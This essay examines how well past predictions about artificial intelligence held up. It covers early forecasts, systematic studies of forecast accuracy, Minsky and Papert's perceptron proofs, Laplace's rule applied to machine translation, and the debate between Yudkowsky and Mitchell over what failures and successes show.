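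In 1963 Claude Shannon surveyed researchers' attempts to make computers imitate a brain, including by simulating its nerve cells. He noted that simulated networks had a few thousand cells at most, compared with ten billion in the brain (the true figure is about 86 billion), and that nobody would have known how to connect ten billion anyway. He expected no "spectacular results within the next decade or two", barring a breakthrough in the study of the nervous system. He was right up to 1983, perhaps partly because a critical 1969 book by Minsky and Seymour Papert helped dry up funding for neural networks. Shannon also said that this line of research was important and had a long-range future, and the networks that now translate and play Go descend from it.

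J.C.R. Licklider, later one of ALPAC's witnesses, reported the other prediction in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). A study group for the US Air Force had estimated that it would be 1980 before machines alone could do much thinking or problem solving of military significance. The estimate was correct as a claim that this would not happen before 1980, but too optimistic as a forecast that it would happen then. Licklider reasoned that it left about five years to develop close cooperation between people and computers and fifteen years to benefit from it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or 500.

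A sceptical prediction that comes true may show little skill. Anyone could name a hundred far-off inventions, predict that none will exist in ten years, and be right nearly every time. Levy's success is more impressive because informed people disagreed with him.

### What the systematic studies found

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature from 1950 onwards and collected 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities. To compare these dates, Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, reduced each prediction to a single year. They used the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range, and the stated year when a forecaster gave a year with a 50 per cent chance. For a survey of experts they used the median answer, so a survey of dozens of people counted as one prediction.

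The predicted dates were often fifty years apart. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years. Over a third of the forecasters expected success 15 to 25 years after they wrote, which was soon enough to make their work seem important but perhaps too late for a failed prediction to embarrass them in mid-career. Armstrong and Sotala tested a popular theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. They rejected it because only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

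Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a column in their spreadsheet. They took it to record whether the forecaster was an expert, but it recorded whether the prediction rested on expert authority, as opposed to a model or an argument. As a result, Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and Rodney Brooks were each counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her, and Armstrong counted the predictions again by the forecasters' backgrounds.

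| Forecasters | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected it in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse, but they suggest that people who set out to build a general intelligence expect it sooner than other AI researchers do.

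By 2012, fifteen of the 95 predictions had failed, and the intervals they gave were much like those in the rest. We cannot tell from these failures whether optimists or sceptics are wrong more often. The 95 did not include people who said "never", because they gave no date. And since nobody had built such a machine, a date could only fail by being too early.

The sample was also narrow. Muehlhauser looked at 65 forecasts by individuals in an edited version of the collection. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists, and 23 from people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

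A survey can include people who would never have published a forecast. In 1972 Donald Michie asked British and American computer scientists when computers would show adult human intelligence. Of those who answered, 27 per cent said within 20 years, 32 per cent said 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent said more than 50. The first group had turned out to be wrong by 1992. Few people would say that any machine had the general intelligence of an adult in 2022, so the second group was probably wrong too, which would mean that nearly six in ten were too optimistic. The 63 respondents were still more cautious than the six early public statements in Wang and Potter's collection, according to AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* notes that public statements tend to be more optimistic than surveys.

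In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues examined five famous cases for hidden assumptions and judged each by what people knew at the time. The Dartmouth proposal of 1955 should have been reliable, because its organisers knew computers as well as anyone and had often solved complicated problems by starting with simple models. They hoped for a significant advance on language, abstraction or self-improving machines in one summer, and were badly wrong. Dreyfus was an outsider who relied only on his own judgement, yet he described the field's difficulties far better, even if he took his conclusions too far. The comparison suggests that credentials are a poor guide, but five cases chosen for their fame cannot show how often insiders or outsiders are right.

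Armstrong and colleagues' study of Kurzweil comes closer to measuring a failure rate, because they scored all the predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Nine volunteers judged the predictions, divided into 172 statements, in random order and counted a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. Of the 531 judgements, 27 per cent were "true", 15 per cent "weakly true", 14 per cent "weakly false" and 32 per cent "false". The volunteers could not classify the rest. Slightly less than half of the classified judgements were in Kurzweil's favour, which Armstrong and colleagues thought impressive for such specific claims. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned gave him scores of 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147.

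*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) summarises several studies of technology forecasts in general, which found very different success rates. Fye and colleagues found in 2013 that 38 to 39 per cent of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 per cent of those for longer periods. If most of the failures were inventions that did not arrive in time, someone who answered every long-range forecast with "not by then" would have been right about 80 per cent of the time or more. The same answer would usually have been wrong for computers and communications, where Albright (2002) judged about 80 per cent of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000 to be correct, compared with less than half in other fields.

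### Whether experts doubt too much or promise too much

Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus are evidence that experts are too quick to say "never", as are recent tournaments in which excellent forecasters expected far too little of language models. Shannon suggested in 1963 that forecasts are usually too conservative because people extend past progress in a straight line, while technology tends to grow exponentially. If a computer's speed goes from 1 to 2 to 4 in successive years, a straight line through the last two figures gives 10 three years later, while continued doubling gives 32. Shannon added that nobody can foresee sudden changes in science that don't follow from past trends.

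There are more dated examples of the opposite error, overestimating machines, including the forecasts by Simon and Good and companies' promises about driverless cars. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes that people exaggerate how widespread the early hype was, but that the most visible predictions consistently underestimated the difficulty of perception and common sense. Researchers also had an incentive to promise too much. Patrick Winston of MIT recalled in 1982 that when funding was scarce, the field had become "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". In *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, Thais (2024) considers researchers a major source of hype, which she thinks can narrow the range of research and lead to bad policy.

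Optimists tended to be wrong about when a machine would do a task, and sceptics about whether one ever would. Simon expected a computer chess champion thirty years too early, while Hofstadter thought that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. This pattern is partly a matter of logic, because a prediction that something will happen can fail only if it has a date, and a prediction that it never will can be refuted but not confirmed. Predictions about whole occupations and human-level intelligence have probably more often promised too much too soon. For tests that a computer can mark, forecasters since 2021 have more often expected too little. The researchers surveyed in 2016 did fairly well on the narrow tasks they were asked about. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their answers with events and found only one result, for Angry Birds, outside their 90 per cent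 range, where they had been too optimistic.

To find out which error is more common, researchers would have to collect predictions without regard to how they turned out. They could read every issue of several journals and newspapers from certain years and record each claim that a machine would or would not do a task by a given date. People who had not seen the claims would then find out when machines first did each task. The optimistic and sceptical claims would have to concern the same tasks or equally hard ones, because otherwise the sceptics could be right more often just by choosing tasks that machines were far from doing.

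In a Metaculus tournament in 2018 and 2019, people made 2,700 predictions about AI. On the questions settled by the time of *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), their average Brier score was 0.146, clearly better than the 0.25 they would have got by always giving a probability of 50 per cent. But the Brier score squares the errors, so it doesn't show whether forecasters expected too much or too little. Averaging the probability minus the outcome would show this, because the result would be positive if they expected too much and negative if they expected too little.

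The team would also need a lot of predictions. Suppose that sceptics are wrong 40 per cent of the time and optimists 50 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the team would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 384

predictions of each kind, and more if many of them depended on the same advance. *Forecasting AI Progress* cites a count of about 1,300 public predictions by 2018, which sounds like plenty. But all of them are about when human-level AI will arrive, so they concern a single event.

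## What present failure can and cannot show about the future

Nobody knows how often claims that a task cannot be automated turn out to be wrong, so people have to judge a new claim by its reasoning. That reasoning usually starts from something machines cannot do now. In 1950 Turing discussed the claim that "you will never be able to make one to do X", where X might be having a sense of humour, falling in love or enjoying strawberries and cream. People seldom gave reasons for such claims, and he suspected that they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for even a slightly different one.

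Turing objected that the sample of machines was too small. Similarly, English children who have met only English speakers may decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly. He also thought that many of the machines' limitations came from their small storage. Until shortly before he wrote, machines that could store even a thousand digits were very rare. Someone could have examined every machine in the world and learned little about machines with a million times as much storage.

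Present failures are still evidence. If a hundred programs fail at a task, another program of the same kind will probably fail too. How much further one can generalise depends on what the failed programs have in common and whether later programs are likely to share it. The translation programs that ALPAC examined all relied on rules written by people.

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), partly reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017), the writer Arthur C. Clarke sorted failed predictions by what the forecaster could have known. A *failure of nerve* occurs when a forecaster has the relevant facts but will not accept what they imply. Clarke's example was the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who "proved" that flight was impossible after George Cayley and others had published the basic facts of aeronautics. A *failure of imagination* occurs when a vital fact is still unknown and the forecaster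 does not allow for that. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting useful energy from atoms "moonshine". Nobody discovered nuclear fission until 1938, so he could not have taken it into account.

Clarke also told of a chief engineer at the British post office who said that Americans needed the telephone but the British, who had plenty of messenger boys, did not. ALPAC's puzzlement that anyone would spend large sums on mechanising translation was rather similar.

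A colleague can correct a failure of nerve by pointing out the fact that the forecaster ignored. If the relevant fact is still undiscovered, the forecaster can only admit that such facts may exist and give a wider range of dates. Bar-Hillel's rejection of learning machines falls somewhere between these two cases. He knew of the idea, but in 1962 nobody had a good way to train a large network or knew that people would one day put trillions of words where computers could read them.

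### No known method, so no method

People who conclude that a task will never be done because nobody knows how to do it now assume that every method worth considering is already known. Many researchers made this mistake about neural networks, even though they started from sound mathematics.

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early learning system for recognising patterns. Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, worked out what such machines can compute. Their perceptron examines a picture of black and white points through a set of simple detectors, each of which gives a 1 or a 0. It multiplies each detector's output φ by a weight a, adds the results and answers yes if

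a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + … + aₙφₙ > θ

where θ is a threshold. Training changes the weights and the threshold but not the detectors.

A perceptron can compute, for example, whether a seesaw will tip to the right. If pebbles can lie at seven evenly spaced places, the perceptron needs one detector for each place, weights of −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a threshold of 0. Pebbles at the first, fifth and seventh places give −3 + 1 + 3 = 1, so the answer is yes.

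Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron cannot determine whether a figure is all in one piece if each detector covers only a small area. One can draw the figures in their proof as three long parallel bars, with a short link at each end that joins the middle bar to either the top or the bottom one. If one link goes up and the other down, all three bars are joined. If both links go to the same outer bar, the other outer bar is separate.

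Suppose that with both links at the top, the total falls 3 short of the threshold, so the perceptron correctly answers no. Moving only the left link down joins all the bars, so the total must rise by more than 3 for the perceptron to correctly answer yes. The same is true of moving only the right link. No detector covers both ends, so the two effects add up. Moving both links therefore raises the total by more than 6, and the perceptron answers yes although the top bar is separate, an error that no choice of weights can avoid.

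Minsky and Papert proved a similar limit for detectors that can take input from anywhere, but only from a few points. On a grid of 100 by 100 points, each detector would need input from many hundreds of points. No later machine can refute these proofs, but they apply only to networks with a single layer of adjustable weights.

Adding a layer can let a network do a task it could not do before. For example, a network cannot detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on just by comparing a weighted sum of the inputs to a threshold, because if each input passes the threshold alone, both together will pass it too. An extra unit that comes on only when both inputs are on, with a weight of −2, solves this. With weights of 1 for the inputs and a threshold of 0.5, the total is 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when only one is on, and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 when both are on.

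Researchers already knew that layered networks could do such things, but they had no good way to train the inner layers. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford tried repeatedly to find one in the early 1960s, and he later said he "couldn't imagine" any way to do it. By about 1965 he was turning to work on antennas.

Minsky and Papert expected the extension to these deeper networks to be "sterile", but they called this an intuitive judgement and thought it worth testing. In a 1971 report for funding agencies, they wrote that people knew virtually nothing about what such machines could do, but that they believed the machines could do "little more than" a simple perceptron.

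The missing method was back-propagation, which Paul Werbos described in a 1974 thesis and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made widely known in 1986. It replaces the sharp threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight makes a small change in the network's final error. The program works backwards from the error, multiplying the effects of each step. If a small increase in a weight raises a unit's output by 0.5 times as much, and an increase in that output raises the error by 0.4 times as much, the weight's effect on the error is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The program then lowers that weight a little and adjusts all the others in the same way.

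Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, asked whether it was more impressive that a network had learned the two-input task at all or that it had learned so slowly, taking 2,232 repetitions. He acknowledged that people had read *Perceptrons* as proof that neural networks were dead, although he and Minsky had shown "something much less than this".

Both men were still pessimistic, and in an expanded edition of their book that year they predicted that networks of this kind would not scale up to large problems. The prediction was wrong, since today's language models have billions of parameters and learn by the same basic procedure. Papert's own essay gives a good reason to have doubted it. He and Minsky had known perceptrons extremely well, yet it sometimes took them years to prove a hunch or discover that it was wrong. This left him with a deep respect for how hard it is to be sure what a computing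 system cannot do.

### People do it this way, so machines must

Bar-Hillel, Pierce, Dreyfus and Hofstadter all described how people perform a task and assumed that a machine would have to perform it in much the same way. But a machine may be able to do it differently, as Susskind argued in response to the economists who wrote about driving.

Turing had already answered one version of the argument, which starts from the fact that nobody can write rules for everything a person should do. A driver knows to stop at a red light and go at a green one, for example, but may have no rule for a fault that turns on both. Turing agreed that the rules could never be complete, but he distinguished rules of conduct, which a person can consciously follow, from laws of behaviour, the laws of nature that apply to a person's body. A person can lack complete rules of conduct and still obey the laws of behaviour.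 Similarly, a neural network that drives a car follows exact rules of arithmetic, although nobody may have given it a rule for the broken traffic light.

Machines may still need some of what people use. According to *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), which summarises a talk by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, it is too hasty to dismiss features of human intelligence as quirks, because any generally intelligent system may need them to some degree. An aeroplane has wings, as a bird does, though it does not flap them. A good translation program seems to need something like knowledge of the sizes of boxes and pens, as Bar-Hillel thought, but people do not have to write that knowledge down. In 1960 he had no way to test whether the essential part was the knowledge or having people write it down.

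### Slow progress so far, so slow progress ahead

ALPAC relied mainly on the record of the previous years. A rule named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough idea of what such a record shows. Suppose that every year has the same unknown chance p of success, and that all values of p from 0 to 1 are equally likely beforehand. The chance of k failures in a row is then the average of (1 − p)ᵏ over all those values, which is 1 ÷ (k + 1). After n years of failure, the chance of at least m more is

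(1 ÷ (n + m + 1)) ÷ (1 ÷ (n + 1)) = (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1)

and the chance of success within those m years is what remains, m ÷ (n + m + 1). In 1966 it was 12 years since the Georgetown demonstration, so n is 12.

| Years after 1966 | Chance of success by then |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/14, or 7% |
| 5 | 5/18, or 28% |
| 10 | 10/23, or 43% |
| 20 | 20/33, or 61% |
| 50 | 50/63, or 79% |

These figures support a prediction of "not soon" but not of "never". Machines came close to matching qualified translators after about 50 years. That wait was long but not extraordinary under the rule, which gives about a one in five chance of a longer one.

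The rule is unfair to anyone who said "never", however, because it assumes that success will come eventually. If all values of p are equally likely, the chance that p is exactly 0 is nil. Suppose instead that there is a 10 per cent chance beforehand that the task is impossible. After 12 failures this rises to

0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/13) ≈ 59 per cent

This apparent evidence for "never" comes from treating a yearly chance of success of 90 per cent as being as likely as one of 2 per cent, since the failures count heavily against the high values. If the only alternative to impossibility is a steady 2 per cent chance each year, 12 failures in a row have a probability of about 78 per cent (0.98¹²), and the probability that the task is impossible rises only from 10 per cent to 12. At 2 per cent a year, the chance of success within 50 years is still 64 per cent. Twelve years of failure are therefore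 good evidence against quick success, but they hardly distinguish an impossible task from one that takes several decades.

The estimate depends somewhat on the starting date. Counting from Weaver's 1949 memorandum gives 17 years of failure and lowers the estimated chance of success within 20 years from 61 to 53 per cent.

A more serious problem is that one year may not be like the next. If researchers get more money or better computers, it makes more sense to count effort than years. The rule then gives a roughly even chance of success by the time total effort has doubled, which might take five years instead of twelve if effort is growing quickly. After 1966, American spending on machine translation fell while computers improved, so it is hard to say even whether overall effort rose or fell. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog that a decade earlier it had been far from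 obvious how well existing methods would work on much faster computers with much more data.

Some tasks also involve little luck from year to year. Suppose workers have dug 12 kilometres of tunnel in 12 years. If the mountain is 13 kilometres thick, they will almost certainly break through next year, and if it is 100, they will not. Laplace's rule gives a 7 per cent chance in both cases because it does not include the mountain's thickness. Anyone who knows how much work remains can make a far better prediction, but researchers often do not know.

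### Forecasts that change the outcome

Forecasts can also affect the chance of success. Suppose a project has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding each year with full funding and a 2 per cent chance without it. A committee predicts that it will not succeed within ten years. If the sponsors ignore the committee, the prediction has a 65 per cent chance of being wrong (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If they believe the committee and cut the funding, that chance drops to 18 per cent. If the project then fails, judging the prediction only by the result gives the committee credit for a failure it helped to cause.

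ALPAC's report may have had this effect on machine translation. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, says that Lighthill's 1973 report in Britain and a similarly negative one in the United States led to sharp funding cuts in both countries. *Perceptrons* is a less clear case, because it probably hastened a decline that had already begun. Papert admitted that he and Minsky were motivated partly by seeing money and effort go into practical uses of neural networks that they thought misguided, and the field shrank after the book appeared. But Widrow had already left the field, and a group at the Stanford Research Institute had switched to robots in the mid-1960s as its funding ran out.

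Predicting that machines will not soon do a task can also prompt somebody to make them do it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, recalls in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) asking a panel of prominent AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. Demis Hassabis was in the room, and Yudkowsky jokes that if the panel had named anything too easy, Hassabis would have had DeepMind do it.

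Optimistic forecasts attract money, which may help them come true, but disappointment can then drive the money away. In 1984 Drew McDermott imagined a future five years away in which autonomous vehicles had failed to appear, every start-up had gone under, and researchers were renaming their projects to escape what people called the "AI Winter". About five years later such a winter began. When Mitchell got her doctorate in 1990, people advised her not to use "artificial intelligence" in job applications.

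Forecasters could make their predictions easier to score by stating how much money and effort they expect to go into the work. If a forecaster predicts that a method will not succeed within ten years even if spending doubles, and sponsors then cut the budget, the lack of results should not count in the forecaster's favour.

### The case against extrapolating from success

Turing's objection also applies to optimists, because a few successes are as poor a guide to all later tasks as a few feeble machines are to all later machines. Mitchell argues that enthusiasts have been making this mistake since the field began. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected Rosenblatt's perceptron to lead to a computer that would walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence. In 1961 Claude Shannon, who wrote more cautiously about simulated brains two years later, confidently expected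 something close to the robots of science fiction within 10 or 15 years. In 2016 *Business Insider* predicted 10 million self-driving cars by 2020, but Waymo's software recall in December 2025 covered only about 3,000 vehicles.

Bar-Hillel called part of the problem the "first-step fallacy", a term Dreyfus later took up. People who commit it treat any improvement in a program as progress towards general intelligence. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared them to someone who says that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Climbing does bring the monkey nearer the moon, but it can't get there by climbing taller trees.

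Mitchell thinks that the names of programs and tests encourage the mistake. In 1976 McDermott complained about programmers who called the main part of a program UNDERSTAND. He suggested they call it G0034 and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something. By 2021 machines had outscored people on tests with names such as "reading comprehension", and journalists wrote headlines saying that computers were getting better than humans at reading. But many such tests allow a machine to learn shortcuts, which are statistical associations that give the right answer for the wrong reason and fail when the material changes.

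People also misjudge which tasks are hard, because they are unaware of most of what their own minds do. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng said that any mental task that takes most people under a second could probably be automated with AI, either already or soon. Mitchell replies that this vastly underestimates the complexity of unconscious thought. A person can see in under a second that a waiter with a full tray has not noticed the step, but that judgment draws on years of experience with people, trays and steps. She also argues that human intelligence is closely connected to having a body, emotions and a social life, and that it is unclear whether intelligence can be separated from these.

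She listed self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions as technologies that had proved much harder to develop than people expected. Driverless taxis now carry the public in several cities, and programs can pass for people in short written conversations, but household robots are still slow and unreliable. In 2021 she wrote that nobody knew how to give machines basic common sense, and language models have since learned a good deal of it from text. However, GPT-6 Astra did far worse on unsolved mathematics problems than on FrontierMath's hardest tier, which is consistent with her argument.

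Mitchell lists translating sentences between hundreds of languages among the tasks that have been relatively easy for machines. Hardly anyone would have called that easy in 1966. People seem to change their judgement of a task's difficulty once a machine has done it, so such judgements are an uncertain guide to how hard the remaining tasks are.

### What Yudkowsky and Mitchell disagree about

Yudkowsky collected cases in which even the inventors thought their invention was far away. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and the brothers flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that nobody could sustain a chain reaction in uranium, and he did it himself three years later. Yudkowsky chose these cases because the doubters were wrong, so the cases do not show how often doubters are wrong. Fermi's forecast was not a bad one,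 since it left a 10 per cent chance that a chain reaction was possible.

Yudkowsky thinks that "fifty years" expresses a state of mind, "I don't see how to do the thing", which feels the same fifty years before an invention as two years before it. He grants that people also said "fifty years" when it was true, and his argument does not depend on how often such predictions fail. Suppose experts say they don't see how to do something in 95 per cent of cases when success is more than ten years away, and in 80 per cent when it is nearer. If the two were equally likely beforehand, hearing this lowers the chance of success within ten years only from 50 to 46 per cent.

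One of his readers replied that such surprises don't necessarily mean anyone reasoned badly. Someone rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1 should expect to need 20 more rolls, however many he has already made. That is still the right expectation just before the roll that succeeds. If breakthroughs come at random like this, a forecaster can give the same waiting time every year without making a mistake.

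Yudkowsky also doubts that researchers account for better tools. He asked on Twitter how long it takes for something the whole field can barely do with neural networks to become something one computer science graduate can do in a week, and the most common answer was five years. If so, researchers who judge the future by how hard their work feels today will be too pessimistic. People at the frontier will always find their work hard, because nobody pays them to do what has become easy.

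Most of the panel had just agreed that human-level AI was very far off. When he asked them his two-year question, they were silent at first, and then two people answered. One said that a robot would not empty a dishwasher without breaking any dishes. The other said that programs would not get 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd's pronoun puzzles. Both were right, though a language model reached 90 per cent on the puzzles in 2019, soon after the two years were up.

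Yudkowsky took the silence as a sign that the panel had no real model of future progress. He argued that if they knew what would be impossible in ten years, they should easily have been able to name lesser things that would be impossible in two. This does not quite follow, because someone can confidently rule out a whole achievement without being able to rule out any of its parts. If human-level AI requires ten separate advances, each with a 70 per cent chance of arriving within ten years, the chance of getting all ten is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. The calculation treats the advances as independent, but a single improvement in language models has often raised scores on many tasks at once. Yudkowsky's argument becomes stronger the more that tasks depend on the same advance.

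Yudkowsky and Mitchell agree about more than their titles suggest. Neither thinks that Deep Blue brought general intelligence much closer. Yudkowsky argues that the first impressive tasks machines master will be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated, so in 1997 people mostly learned that chess was easier than they had thought. Both believe that nobody understands intelligence well enough to say which pieces are missing.

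Yudkowsky and Mitchell disagree about what later successes show. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo's methods were fairly general, while Mitchell stressed that learning systems often fail to transfer what they have learned to new situations. So far each has been partly right. The same basic methods now produce programs that translate, write and prove theorems, which suggests the methods are general, but a program's skill at one task can still be a poor predictor of its skill at a slightly different one.

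Mitchell and Yudkowsky also draw different conclusions from not knowing what is missing. In the tunnel comparison, nobody knows how thick the mountain is. Mitchell points out that earlier diggers repeatedly announced daylight, then found more rock. Yudkowsky argues that a digger one metre from the far side sees the same rock as one in the middle. Both points can be true, and neither is enough to predict when the tunnel will be finished.

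Their practical concerns also differ. Yudkowsky wants people to work on the safety of advanced AI without waiting for agreement that it is near. He cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's comparison that if aliens were due to land in thirty years, we would start preparing today. Mitchell worries more about the consequences of failed promises, as in the late 1980s, when funding and jobs disappeared and the field's reputation suffered.
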